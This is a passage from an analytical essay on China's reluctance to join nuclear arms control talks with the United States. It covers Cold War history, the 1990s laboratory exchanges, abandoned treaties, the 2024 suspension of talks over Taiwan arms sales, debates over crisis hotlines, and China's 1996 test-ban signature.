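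When the three existing nuclear powers began negotiating a test ban in 1958, China assumed that they wanted to stop China and France from developing nuclear weapons, and it was at least partly right. Gallagher describes preventing a Chinese bomb as one of the earliest objectives of US-Soviet arms control. Mao's habit of calling nuclear weapons "paper tigers" worried the Kennedy administration so much that it considered preventive military action.

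In July 1963 Averell Harriman, the American negotiator in Moscow, sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against China's nuclear programme. Khrushchev was not interested, according to Gallagher partly because Washington was less worried about France's nuclear ambitions than about China's, and partly because he expected, correctly, that Mao would be "more restrained" once he had the bomb. The negotiators still finished the test ban treaty.

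This episode is strong evidence for the Chinese suspicion, since American officials did use arms control talks to explore ways of stopping China from building a nuclear bomb. But it happened more than sixty years ago, and that aim became obsolete when China tested a bomb in 1964.

The United States also directed its missile defence plans at China early on. In September 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a limited system to protect American cities from intercontinental missiles that China had not yet built. Wu describes the decision as a compromise with American generals, who saw the system as a first step towards one aimed at the Soviet Union. China was therefore partly a pretext, but this probably did not reassure Chinese leaders.

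### The laboratories and the Cox Report

China and the United States came closest to treating nuclear weapons as a shared problem in the 1990s. The Clinton administration hoped to build cooperative relationships with its former communist adversaries. Under its Lab-to-Lab programme, American and Chinese scientists discussed technical questions and ran demonstration projects on arms control and non-proliferation. According to Gallagher, when China signed the test ban treaty in 1996, it also hoped for joint work on keeping warheads safe and reliable without testing them.

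Congress put a stop to these exchanges, starting with restrictions on military contacts with China in 1998, a year before the Cox Report accused China of stealing warhead designs. Gallagher writes that critics of the exchanges assumed China would always depend on outsiders for military innovation, so cutting it off would preserve the American lead. The defence authorisation act for 2000 barred exposing Chinese military personnel to a long list of subjects and places, including all nuclear operations and the Defense Department's laboratories.

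Closing the laboratories to China was a reasonable precaution if it was stealing warhead designs. But the United States kept asking China to be more open about its forces while sharply cutting back the joint activities that might have made openness more comfortable. Chinese officers had suspected all along that the Americans wanted military exchanges to gather intelligence and intimidate China. By 1999, officials in both countries regarded the contacts as a cover for spying.

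Other events that year added to Beijing's mistrust. In May, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war, and China suspended military contacts in protest. Later in the year, the US Senate voted against the test ban treaty, which China had signed after cutting short a series of tests. Gallagher thinks China learned from this period that democracy makes the United States an unreliable partner, because Congress can block an agreement that a president has signed.

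### The abandoned treaties

A new president can also abandon an agreement that already works. In 2000 President Clinton decided against a national missile defence that would have exceeded the limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002. Secretary of State Colin Powell told China that the new defences were for small threats such as North Korea, but Gallagher notes that the plans the administration presented elsewhere seemed large enough to neutralise many more missiles than China had.

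In 2019 the United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Russian land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Washington said Russia was cheating. Chinese officials called this a pretext and said the real motive was to deploy new missiles in Europe and Asia. Hiim and Trøan quote Ling Shengli, a Chinese academic who wrote in the military's newspaper that the withdrawal was "entirely logical" because the United States keeps only the treaties that serve its interests.

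Chinese officials had some reason to think the withdrawal was about China. Wu notes that one of the Trump administration's reasons was that the treaty did not restrict China's missiles. But China may be slightly responsible for the treaty's end. Zhao (2020), in *Opportunities for Nuclear Arms Control Engagement With China*, points out that Russia complained in the mid-2000s that other countries, particularly China, could build missiles that Russia could not. If China had addressed those complaints, Zhao argues, Moscow would have had one less reason to develop the missile that the United States said violated the treaty.

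US withdrawals from arms control treaties are good evidence that American commitments may not last, but not that Washington uses treaties to contain its rivals, since a government that valued them mainly for containment would be reluctant to leave. China has more reason to worry that it might give up something it could not get back, such as the secrecy of its launch sites, in exchange for a promise that the next president could cancel. That worry would justify insisting on steps that are simultaneous or easy to reverse, but not refusing to talk, and China could withdraw from a treaty too.

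### What arms control did to the Soviet Union

Wu's history offers some support for the idea that arms control was mainly an American weapon, with the Soviet Union as its chief victim. American negotiators spent decades trying to restrict the Soviet Union's heaviest land-based missiles, the largest of which could lift about seven times as much as the standard American missile. They designed the limits in one treaty so that the Soviet Union could replace land-based missiles with submarine-launched ones, but not the reverse. In the first round of talks, Henry Kissinger had the American side attach a demand for on-site inspections to proposals he did not want, because he knew Moscow would refuse.

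Yet Wu concludes that arms control served both superpowers. By the time of the 1972 agreements, the Soviet Union had more offensive missiles than the United States and was adding about 200 a year, while the United States planned to add none. The United States got limits on Soviet missiles by accepting limits on a large missile defence that Congress did not intend to fund anyway. Wu calls the long negotiations an "anchor of stability" in the US-Soviet relationship and thinks China may not be able to avoid some form of arms control for much longer. Zhou, a retired Chinese senior colonel, argues in *US and China should learn from the Cold War* that Washington and Moscow kept up professional contacts despite their hostility and that Beijing and Washington should do the same.

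Two writers cannot speak for the Chinese establishment, but they show that a Chinese strategist can study the Soviet case closely without concluding that arms control was a trap. Billingslea's threat also weakens the case for seeing it as one, because he was boasting about winning an arms race. A Chinese leader who wanted to avoid bankruptcy would therefore have more reason to accept limits than to reject them.

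### What the build-up is for

Leaders who expect no good faith from Washington may prefer to become too strong to coerce. In Zhao's 2024 account, this is the main purpose of China's nuclear expansion. Xi took power in 2012 expecting the United States to resist China more as China caught up. He believes a larger arsenal will convince Americans that China's rise is inevitable, and so lead them to treat China with more respect on issues from Taiwan to export controls.

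Zhao's evidence is largely the language of Chinese leaders. In December 2012 Xi told missile force commanders to build a "powerful" force, a word his predecessors had rarely used for it. In March 2021 he ordered the armed forces to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrence, something the party's plan had not done a few months earlier. A source close to Xi told the Wall Street Journal that nuclear inferiority "could only lead to growing U.S. pressure on China". Zhao finds similar reasoning in 1964, when Mao chose to test a device as soon as it was ready rather than wait for a usable weapon, because the point of nuclear weapons was to "scare people".

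Zhao also argues that American weapons do not explain the timing of China's nuclear buildup. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after President Reagan announced his missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. If interceptors were the main worry, better decoys or more manoeuvrable missiles would have been a more cost-effective answer than hundreds of silos.

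The rival military explanation, which Zhao calls the conventional wisdom, is that China is protecting its ability to retaliate. Zhao's point about timing does not rule this out, because China was much poorer in 1983 and 2002 and its leaders were putting economic growth first. Zhao also acknowledges that the silos would make a disarming strike harder.

If China meant the silos as a signal, it is also strange that its state media called them windmills. Zhao argues that Beijing expected American intelligence to find the build-up and denied it publicly to deflect international pressure. That may be right, but then neither openness nor secrecy could count as evidence against the theory.

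A third group of analysts thinks China wants the weapons for coercion, especially over Taiwan, where the stability-instability paradox would work in its favour. Zhao cites Chinese military writings, disclosed in the mid-2000s, in which the missile force prepared to threaten nuclear use in response to major conventional attacks, a step termed "lowering the nuclear coercion threshold". Accurate regional missiles such as the DF-26 would make such threats more credible. Zhao doubts that this motive explains the whole build-up, because more than 300 silos for intercontinental missiles have no direct role in a regional nuclear exchange.

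These accounts can all be partly true, and Zhao thinks that different parts of the arsenal serve different purposes. But they have different implications for talks:

| Main purpose of the build-up | What might persuade China to stop | How China would probably see a limit on warheads |
|---|---|---|
| A political signal | American acceptance of China's rise and its political system | As a loss of status, unless it came with recognition as an equal |
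| Assured retaliation | Limits on missile defence and precision weapons | As tolerable, if enough warheads would survive an attack |
| Coercion over Taiwan | Very little short of American withdrawal from the dispute | As tolerable only if it left the regional missiles alone |

Better knowledge of American motives could help in the first two cases but not in the third, because the two governments would still want incompatible things. Zhao finds no evidence that Chinese leaders have committed to matching the American arsenal and suspects they are deciding one step at a time, in which case outsiders may still be able to influence them.

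Zhao expects the political strategy to fail. If Americans respond to the build-up with tougher policies, Chinese leaders may conclude that their arsenal is still too small to earn respect.

### Why Americans mistrust China

American officials have their own grievances. Zhao writes that Xi broke his pledge not to militarise China's artificial islands in the South China Sea. China's foreign ministry dismissed a reported test of an orbital hypersonic weapon as a civilian experiment, and Fu Cong said claims of a nuclear expansion were untrue. China also promised in 1994 and 2000 to restrict its missile exports, but Gallagher notes that major questions remained about whether it had complied.

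Americans also remember the military exchanges of the 1990s as one-sided. They gave Chinese officers detailed briefings and offered visits to sensitive sites, hoping for similar treatment in return. China let senior Americans into some installations that none had visited before and published its first white papers on security and arms control, steps that American participants considered "minimal and marginal". Many American experts now expect China to accept any concession and give nothing back, which makes them less willing to offer one.

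China's record on nuclear testing used to be a good reason to doubt these complaints. In 2019 Gallagher cited China's moratorium, in place since 1996, as evidence that it keeps commitments even when it has reasons to break them. The United States now alleges that China has resumed testing, and the Arms Control Association reports that officials from the two countries have met quietly this year to discuss the allegation. If it is true, China has violated the most important limit it ever accepted on its own weapons.

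### Why mistrust did not stop Washington and Moscow

The United States and the Soviet Union trusted each other no more than the United States and China do now. In 1960, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles in 1961, but the Soviets had only 10 to 25. In the 1970s, an outside panel advising the CIA concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking to win a nuclear war. Wu says later interviews with Soviet officials disproved this.

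The Soviet side was just as suspicious. In the first strategic arms talks, it refused to provide any data on its nuclear forces, so the negotiators worked from American figures and used American code names for Soviet missiles. When an American general displayed a map of Soviet missile sites, a Soviet general took him aside and asked him not to show it again, because the civilians in the Soviet delegation were not cleared to see such information.

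These governments could still reach agreements because each had something the other wanted, and satellites let them check the results. Two sides can trade missile limits for interceptor limits without thinking well of each other. China has seldom received an offer of that kind. The United States has rejected limits on its missile defences, and in 2021 Hiim and Trøan found few specific American proposals that might suit China's interests. Without a concrete offer, Chinese officials can judge a proposal only by the motives they attribute to the people making it, so mistrust hinders talks mainly by making vague offers look sinister.

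The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also helped, by convincing American and Soviet leaders that a nuclear war could start without either side intending it. They set up a hotline the next year. China has had no comparable crisis with the United States, and Zhao reports that many Chinese experts consider accidental escalation unlikely. They also tend to blame the United States alone for whatever danger exists. For instance, foreign analysts worry that American commanders could mistake a conventionally armed DF-26 missile for a nuclear-armed one. Some Chinese experts reply that the real problem is American readiness to launch while under attack, which would mean China has nothing to fix.

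Mistrust leads each side to prefer the kind of agreement that the other finds hardest to accept. Zhao writes that Chinese diplomats increasingly insist on legally binding agreements, because they think the West can manipulate informal rules. A binding treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. Americans who doubt that China would comply want strict verification, which China has long considered intrusive.

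Washington and Moscow also had years of practice. Their scientists began meeting at the Pugwash conferences on nuclear dangers in 1957, and Wu credits such unofficial contacts with helping the two governments recognise common interests. The closest American and Chinese equivalent was the unofficial dialogue that lost its Pentagon funding in 2019. According to CGSR, the funding agency had spent about $5 million over fifteen years and withdrew because Chinese participation was declining and Americans were frustrated that China would not agree to an official dialogue. The United States and China held official arms control talks in November 2023, but China suspended them over American arms sales to Taiwan before a second round took place.

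## Political relations first: Taiwan and the use of talks as leverage

China suspended the arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Diplomats call this linkage, which means making one subject depend on another. American officials usually argue for compartmentalisation, which means keeping nuclear talks separate from other disputes, because the two countries need the talks most when relations are worst. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in June 2023 that the United States was ready to engage China "without preconditions" (Kuramitsu, 2023, *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*).

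Washington has not always followed this rule. In 1969 President Nixon delayed the first strategic arms talks with Moscow, partly because he hoped to get Soviet help over Vietnam. According to the Arms Control Association, the Biden administration broke off a strategic stability dialogue with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The administration later wanted to talk again. Pranay Vaddi, a White House official, said in CSIS's *The U.S. Arms Control Agenda* that it had "left an open door to arms control engagement". But by then Russia refused to talk because of American support for Ukraine.

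China considers Taiwan, a self-governing democracy that Beijing claims as its territory, its most important dispute with the United States. Under the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States sells Taiwan weapons to defend itself. In a 1982 communiqué with Beijing, Washington said it intended to reduce these sales gradually, but it set no end date and the sales continue. Chinese officials therefore see each new sale as both a broken promise and interference in China's internal affairs.

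### The case for settling politics first

The Chinese argument for linking arms control to political relations starts from the idea that wars grow out of political disputes. Zhao writes that for China's leaders, a stable relationship means above all that the United States accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists with it peacefully and respects China's "core interests", which include Taiwan. On this reasoning, a nuclear war between the two countries would probably grow out of a conflict over Taiwan, and a hotline or advance notice of missile tests would do nothing to resolve that dispute.

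Zhao has some sympathy for this. He thinks it is getting harder to keep nuclear stability separate from the wider rivalry, and that the most effective way to reduce nuclear risk is to address the underlying political issues. But he also sees some merit in the conventional view that governments should protect nuclear relations from political ones.

The Cold War supports the Chinese argument better than Americans tend to admit, at least for treaties. The 1972 agreements on missiles and interceptors came eight months after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France reached an agreement on Berlin, where a war between them was most likely to start. But Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, before they had settled anything about Berlin. This suggests that political accommodation may help governments agree to limit their weapons but isn't necessary for a hotline.

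Taiwan is also harder to settle than Berlin was. The Berlin agreement left the city divided, which both sides could tolerate, but China's government does not accept Taiwan's present status as permanent. If nuclear talks cannot begin until Taiwan is settled, they may be delayed for decades.

Erickson (2019), in *US-China Military-to-Military Relations*, lists what Chinese officials and officers typically ask for before military relations can improve. They want the United States to end arms sales to Taiwan, terminate the Taiwan Relations Act, repeal legal restrictions on military contacts and stop reconnaissance close to China's coast. No president could meet all of these conditions alone, because only Congress could terminate the act or repeal the restrictions. Yet the two militaries have met many times without the United States meeting any of the conditions, so China does not treat them as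 prerequisites for contact.

### From the 2021 summit to the 2024 suspension

In November 2021 Biden and Xi talked by video for about three and a half hours. Sullivan said afterwards that they had agreed to "look to begin to carry forward discussion on strategic stability" (Brunnstrom, Martina and Daly, Reuters). The promise was very tentative, and Sullivan distinguished it from the formal dialogue with Russia, which he called "far more mature". Beijing said it was ready for two-way talks on strategic security "on the basis of equality and mutual respect".

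The two governments did not hold arms control talks for another two years. In that time, China cut military contacts over US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across its territory.

On 6 November 2023 Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, met Mallory Stewart, an assistant secretary of state, in Washington. It was the first such meeting in nearly five years. Both governments called it candid, in-depth and constructive, but their accounts have little else in common. The State Department said the Americans had stressed the need for more Chinese nuclear transparency and for practical steps to reduce risks, including in space.

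China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) gives a longer list of topics, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, cooperation among the P5, nuclear security, export controls, biological and chemical weapons, and space. China's own arsenal is not on the list. The ministry also said that the two countries should "earnestly respect each other's sovereignty, security and development interests". Chinese diplomats use this wording about Taiwan, among other issues, so the ministry was hinting at a link between arms control and political disputes eight months before it suspended the talks.

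The Americans were disappointed. A senior official told Reuters, "I wouldn't say we learned anything new from them." Stewart later said in Arms Control Today's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) that the Chinese delegation could not answer many questions and brought no proposals.

The United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline and find ways to avoid dangerous encounters in space. Stewart described the launch notices as a minimal step, similar to what China already had with Russia. On 15 May 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, Stewart's superior at the State Department, told a Senate committee that China had given no substantive response and had declined a second meeting (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024, *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals*).

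China had already made its own proposal in February 2024, when Sun called for a no-first-use agreement among the nuclear powers. Stewart said that the United States would discuss it, but asked how China's existing pledge fitted with its build-up and its work on launch on warning. Jenkins told the senators that other parts of the government would have to consider it. By the spring, each government was waiting for the other to respond to its proposal. China was asking for much more, since a no-first-use agreement would change American nuclear policy, while a launch notice would change very little. But its proposal shows that it did not think relations were too hostile for any nuclear diplomacy.

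Experts from the two countries also met unofficially in Shanghai in March. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here’s Why*, Kulacki (2024) reports that China sent 17 people, led by a former head of its nuclear weapons laboratory, and that the Chinese side insisted on a session for young scholars despite American objections. But one Chinese veteran of these meetings told Kulacki's organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, that he had "lost heart" and that the chance to avoid an arms race had gone.

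At a foreign ministry press conference on 17 July 2024, a reporter from the state-run China News Service asked about American complaints that China had refused a second round of talks. The spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that the United States had kept selling arms to Taiwan despite repeated protests, which had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere for continuing the arms control consultations" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2024*, 2024). He said that China had therefore decided to "hold off discussion" of a new round, and that Washington must respect China's core interests and "create necessary conditions" for dialogue.

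State Department spokesman Matthew Miller replied the same day that China had "chosen to follow Russia's lead" in making arms control depend on other problems. In remarks quoted by VOA's *PRC Suspends Nuclear Arms Talks With the United States*, Miller said this approach undermined strategic stability and made an arms race more likely. He added that the United States would keep strengthening its partners' defences and remained open to measures that reduced risks.

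The dates do not fit Lin's explanation very well. Liang (2024), in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*, lists the government-run sales to Taiwan that Washington had approved since the November meeting:

| Date of approval | What the United States would supply | Value |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Military electronics and support | $300 million |
| February 2024 | Military electronics and support | $75 million |
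| 5 June 2024 | Spare and repair parts for F-16 fighters | $300 million |
| 18 June 2024 | Drones and loitering munitions | $360 million |

The total is about $1 billion, and nearly two-thirds of it came in June, after China had declined to meet. Congress had also set aside $2 billion in April to finance Taiwanese arms purchases, which may have mattered more to Beijing than the electronics. Taiwan could therefore have been the reason from the start, but China did not say so publicly until Americans had spent weeks accusing it of stonewalling. The ministry also appears to have prepared for the question that prompted Lin's answer.

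Kulacki thinks arms sales were only part of the reason. Lin also mentioned other American actions that damaged trust, which Kulacki takes to include tariffs, technology restrictions and more military activity around China. The November meeting had also disappointed both sides. The Americans learned little about China's forces, and the Chinese saw no sign that Washington would stop treating China as a competitor. Kulacki thinks the gloomy reports from Shanghai very likely influenced the decision, although this is an inference about what Chinese leaders read and how they interpreted it.

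### Two cuts in military contacts

China had used contacts as leverage in this way before, mostly military ones. In January 2010 the Obama administration announced $6.4 billion of arms sales to Taiwan, including Patriot interceptors and Black Hawk helicopters. China suspended military exchanges the next day. President Hu still came to Washington in April for Obama's summit on nuclear security, but in June China declined to receive Defense Secretary Robert Gates. Gates went to Beijing in January 2011, about a year after the suspension began.

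China made broader cuts in August 2022, after Pelosi's visit to Taipei. It cancelled talks between regional commanders and on defence policy, along with meetings on safety at sea, and suspended cooperation on climate change, drug trafficking and other civilian matters. Close calls between the two militaries continued. USIP's *Three Takeaways on U.S.-China Relations After the Shangri-La Summit* describes two from around the start of June 2023. A Chinese fighter flew dangerously near an American aircraft over the South China Sea, and a Chinese warship cut across the bow of an American one in the Taiwan Strait.

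That month Cui Tiankai, a retired Chinese ambassador to Washington, urged the United States to ease its deployments near China as an act of "good faith" if it wanted high-level defence talks to resume, according to BusinessWorld's *Conflict with the US would be an ‘unbearable disaster,’ says China*. Biden and Xi agreed to restore military contacts in San Francisco in November 2023, fifteen months after China cut them, although Washington had not announced any easing of its deployments.

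The United States could have avoided the 2010 cut by withholding the weapons, but no president can forbid a Speaker of the House to travel, so China punished the Biden administration for something it did not fully control. Both times, China restored contacts when its leader wanted a successful meeting with the American president, although American policy on Taiwan had not changed. Gates's trip came days before Hu's state visit to Washington, and the 2023 agreement came at a summit.

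This fits a cycle that *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) traces to the 1990s. China usually suspends contacts during a crisis, then negotiates new ones to repair relations. The first telephone link between the presidents, in 1998, came out of talks that followed a 1996 confrontation in the Taiwan Strait.

### Is China selling its attendance?

Critics see linkage as a bargaining tactic. Feng writes that Beijing uses the promise of dialogue, and the threat of leaving it, to extract concessions from Washington. Brian Hart, a China specialist at CSIS, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that part of Beijing's goal in 2024 was to tie Taiwan to subjects that matter to Washington, so that Americans would conclude they could get nothing done without addressing Taiwan.

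China's choice of which talks to continue in 2024 supports Hart. Chinese officials met Americans in Geneva on 14 May to discuss artificial intelligence, and the two countries' defence ministers met on 31 May. If relations were too hostile for arms control talks, they should have been too hostile for these meetings as well. China held back the arms control talks, which Washington wanted more than Beijing did.

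Feng's main evidence is a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan that Congress first cleared in January 2026 and that still lacked President Trump's approval in November. Feng expected Trump to keep Taipei waiting if he wanted Xi to attend the G20 summit in Miami in December. The package is more than thirteen times the size of the approvals China complained about in July 2024, so a ten-month delay would be a considerable gain for China.

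But the delay in the arms package does not show that China used nuclear talks to obtain it. Trump wanted several things from Xi in 2026, including his presence at summits, and had not publicly tied the package to arms control. Large arms sales can also run late for ordinary reasons. If Trump was trading the weapons for Xi's goodwill, he would probably have done so even without nuclear talks. Feng also predicted that Xi would ask for a smaller American military presence in the Pacific in exchange for more talks, but the joint statement from Shenzhen contained no such concession.

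Earlier attempts brought China even less. The Obama administration did not cancel the 2010 sales. In October 2024, three months after China suspended the arms control talks, the Biden administration approved about $2 billion more in weapons for Taiwan. If linkage was meant to extract concessions, it mostly failed until 2026. It may still have been worth trying, because China gave up very little by suspending talks it did not much want.

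Daniel Rice, an analyst of Chinese strategy, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Beijing avoids weapons agreements to stay free to modernise. If so, Taiwan is mainly an excuse, and no concession would produce serious talks. In Feng's account, by contrast, China would agree to talks in return for the right concessions, though only to talk. The Chinese argument, if sincere, implies that China would negotiate seriously once political relations improved.

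The three explanations would be easy to tell apart if the United States stopped selling arms to Taiwan, but it is not going to do so. The closest approximation came in 2026, when relations between the presidents improved, Trump left the arms package unapproved, and China agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks. Both the sincere reading and the leverage reading predict this agreement. The excuse reading does not, unless the dialogue turns out to be without substance. Approval of the package would be a better test, because China would then have to decide whether to give up a dialogue that its own leader had announced.

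Chinese officials may not distinguish between these motives as sharply as outsiders do. A government that sincerely believes American support for Taiwan is the most likely cause of war will not think it cynical to use talks to reduce that support. In late May 2026, officers from the two countries met in Hawaii to discuss safety at sea and in the air. China Daily's *To show its sincerity for talks, US should rein in its allies* (2026) reported the meeting and made the political demand in its title, though that demand had not stopped the officers from meeting.

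### The seat-belt argument

Some Chinese resistance concerns the crisis tools themselves, such as hotlines and rules for safe encounters. American ships and aircraft regularly patrol near China's coast and gather intelligence, and Beijing wants them to stop. The risk of a collision that leads to a fight might make American commanders cautious. If crisis tools reduce that risk, the United States may patrol more often or come closer. Freeman and McFarland say Chinese leaders see these tools as "seatbelts for speeders", since a driver with a seat belt might drive faster.

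China also objects in principle, because agreeing on how foreign warships should behave near its coast could imply that they are entitled to be there. RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, says that Chinese leaders may see security talks as an unacceptable endorsement of the status quo. Michael Green, who advised President George W. Bush on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that China does not want to make American patrols easier.

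Chinese officials have used similar language. Foreign Minister Qin Gang said in March 2023 that if the United States "continues to speed down the wrong path, no amount of guardrails can prevent derailing", as VOA reported. Qin claimed only that guardrails would be useless, which is weaker than claiming that they make Americans drive faster. Three months later, hours after a Chinese warship had rushed an American destroyer, the defence minister, Li Shangfu, advised, "Mind your own business" (Breaking Defense, *‘Mind your own business’*, 2023).

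Americans who have tried to call Beijing in a crisis have usually failed. The list below comes mostly from Freeman and McFarland, but the number of calls in 2001 comes from Green and the delay in 2009 from Fortune (2023).

| Date | Incident | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
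| 2001 | An American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide | President Bush tries 12 times to reach Jiang and fails |
| 2009 | Chinese vessels surround an American surveillance ship | Military officials talk about 24 hours later |
| 2016 | A Chinese ship seizes an American underwater drone | The defence hotline apparently goes unused |
| 2020 | Beijing fears an American attack | General Mark Milley reaches his counterpart |
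| 2022 | Pelosi visits Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin cannot reach theirs |
| 2023 | The United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses Austin's call |

David Sedney, who negotiated the defence hotline for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese officials did answer test calls and calls offering Chinese holiday greetings.

The unanswered calls are consistent with the seat-belt argument, but there are other good explanations. Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute in Hawaii, says that senior Chinese officers have no authority to speak to foreign militaries in a crisis until party leaders approve their message. Chinese military writings also treat a crisis as a chance to gain political advantage, and RSIS suggests that answering too early might look like giving in. Doshi (2020) points out that China rarely uses its crisis lines with India,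 the Philippines, Japan or Vietnam either. Fear of encouraging American patrols cannot explain its behavior with those countries.

There is little evidence that crisis channels make states bolder. Freeman and McFarland rely on the pattern of Chinese behaviour and on what experts say Chinese leaders think. This is reasonable evidence that Beijing believes crisis channels have this effect, but it doesn't show that Beijing is right. The analogy is also weak. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had cancelled out the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving less carefully, but later studies of seat-belt laws mostly found that the laws saved lives.

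The history of American patrols gives little support to the seat-belt argument that safety rules and military channels encourage them. In 2014 the two governments agreed on rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and a year later the United States began sending warships close to China's new artificial islands. This sequence fits the argument, but China's construction of the islands is a far simpler explanation. When China closed most military channels in 2022, American ships kept sailing through the Taiwan Strait. If the channels had been encouraging the patrols, closing them should have made Washington more cautious.

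The call that China took in 2020 is better evidence against the argument. According to Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022), American messages through defence channels helped to calm Chinese fears of an attack on outposts in the South China Sea. Freeman and McFarland add that unofficial contacts had passed these fears on to the Pentagon. China took the call because it feared an attack, whereas during the balloon incident it was angry and the United States wanted to talk more than China did.

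If safety makes states bolder, it should make China bolder too. Doshi writes that China uses dangerous intercepts to discourage American operations near its coast by making them riskier. A reliable hotline would also make those intercepts safer, so Chinese pilots could fly closer. China's resistance makes sense only if it believes that danger helps it more than it helps the United States. That may be true near China's shores, but it is less true farther away. Doshi notes that the two militaries increasingly meet outside Asia, where China has as much reason as the United States to keep accidents under control.

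Both the Chinese and American governments believe that making the other side safer would make it more aggressive, though neither has much evidence for this. When American officials refuse to acknowledge mutual vulnerability, they argue that a China safe from nuclear attack would take more risks with conventional forces. They are therefore not in a good position to dismiss the same reasoning when China uses it.

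Not all Chinese experts accept the argument. CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* introduces a translated article in which Zhang Tuosheng of Peking University called stronger crisis management the "top priority" in security relations with the United States and Japan. The argument also has little bearing on two of the three proposals that China left unanswered in 2024. A crisis hotline might conceivably embolden an American captain patrolling near the Chinese coast, but the other two, notice of missile tests and a way to keep satellites apart, would not make that patrol any safer.

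## What China has agreed to, and what that shows about the reasons

China has signed only one treaty that restricts how it develops its own nuclear weapons, in 1996, when its arsenal was much weaker than it is now. It has also exchanged pledges with the United States and Russia, kept up unofficial talks, and agreed in November 2026 to a dialogue on nuclear risks. These agreements are a good test of the five reasons, because any reason that truly prevents China from negotiating should have prevented them too.

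### The test ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Countries that stop testing must rely on old test data, computer simulations and checks on stored weapons. China had carried out 46 tests by 1996. Gallagher counts 1,030 American tests, 715 Soviet and Russian, 210 French and 45 British, so China accounted for about 2 per cent of the five countries' total. Britain could use American data as well as its own. China also had less powerful computers than the others and less money for checking its stockpile.

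The timing of the test ban was also bad for China. In 1992 Congress halted American nuclear tests and told the next administration to seek a worldwide ban by 1996. China was then in the middle of a test series. It wanted to replace liquid-fuel missiles in silos with solid-fuel missiles on mobile launchers, which needed smaller warheads. It also wanted safer warheads and was considering putting several on one missile. Experts from China's weapons laboratory and armed forces said that stopping tests early hurt China more than the other nuclear powers.

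China could have dragged out the test ban negotiations, because the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus. Instead, it made several concessions in the final year. It stopped asking for a no-first-use agreement and gave up an exemption for "peaceful" nuclear explosions, such as those for digging canals. It also agreed that countries could use their own satellites and sensors to justify a request for an inspection, although few countries had good ones and China feared that powerful states would use inspections to spy. Working from evidence up to the autumn of 1995, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston had wrongly predicted that China would cooperate enough to improve its image but would not accept a ban in 1996 if the ban held back Chinese weapons.

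China gave way on some points but insisted, along with many other countries, that the treaty could take effect only after India, Pakistan, Israel and the five recognised nuclear powers had ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, so nobody can yet demand an inspection in China. Chinese officials had also concluded that they could deter an attack without further tests. But China stopped testing without waiting for the treaty to take effect, so it accepted most of the military disadvantages straight away.

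China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 even though it preserved a large American lead in test data, which weakens the argument that China resists arms control because the arsenals are unequal. The signing also weakens the argument that political relations must come first, since the United States had sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan six months earlier during a confrontation with China. It fits better with the argument about mutual vulnerability. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty still limited American interceptors in 1996, so China could accept older warhead designs with less fear that a missile shield would make them useless.

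### Pledges and launch notices

In 1994 China and Russia promised not to target nuclear weapons at each other and not to use them first against each other. Russia had withdrawn its general no-first-use pledge the year before. In 1998 China and the United States also promised not to target each other, but the United States did not add a no-first-use pledge, so China accepted less than it had obtained from Russia. The 1998 promise was mostly symbolic, since neither country could check it and missile crews can load new targets within minutes.

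Advance notice of missile launches is more useful. China signed a notification agreement with Russia in 2009 and extended it for ten years in 2020, but gave no substantive answer when the United States proposed something similar. Yet on 25 September 2024, two months after suspending the arms control talks, China told Washington that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. It had not tested one over the open ocean since 1980. Japan's government said it had received no notice.

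The size of the arsenals cannot explain this difference, because Russia's stockpile is larger than the American one. Secrecy is not a good explanation either, since American satellites detect the launches anyway. China may simply trust Russia more, or it may have been withholding something Washington wanted. The 2024 notice did not commit China to giving another, which fits its position that transparency must be voluntary. China also had practical reasons to give notice, since a surprise launch over the Pacific could have alarmed American commanders.

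China gave up even less by joining the January 2022 statement of the five recognised nuclear powers. Its main sentence, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", came from Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. According to Gallagher, China saw this as support for its own view that nuclear weapons are only for retaliation. The five also reaffirmed that they did not target one another. China joined the statement when its relations with Washington were poor, and it did not ask the others to cut their arsenals first.

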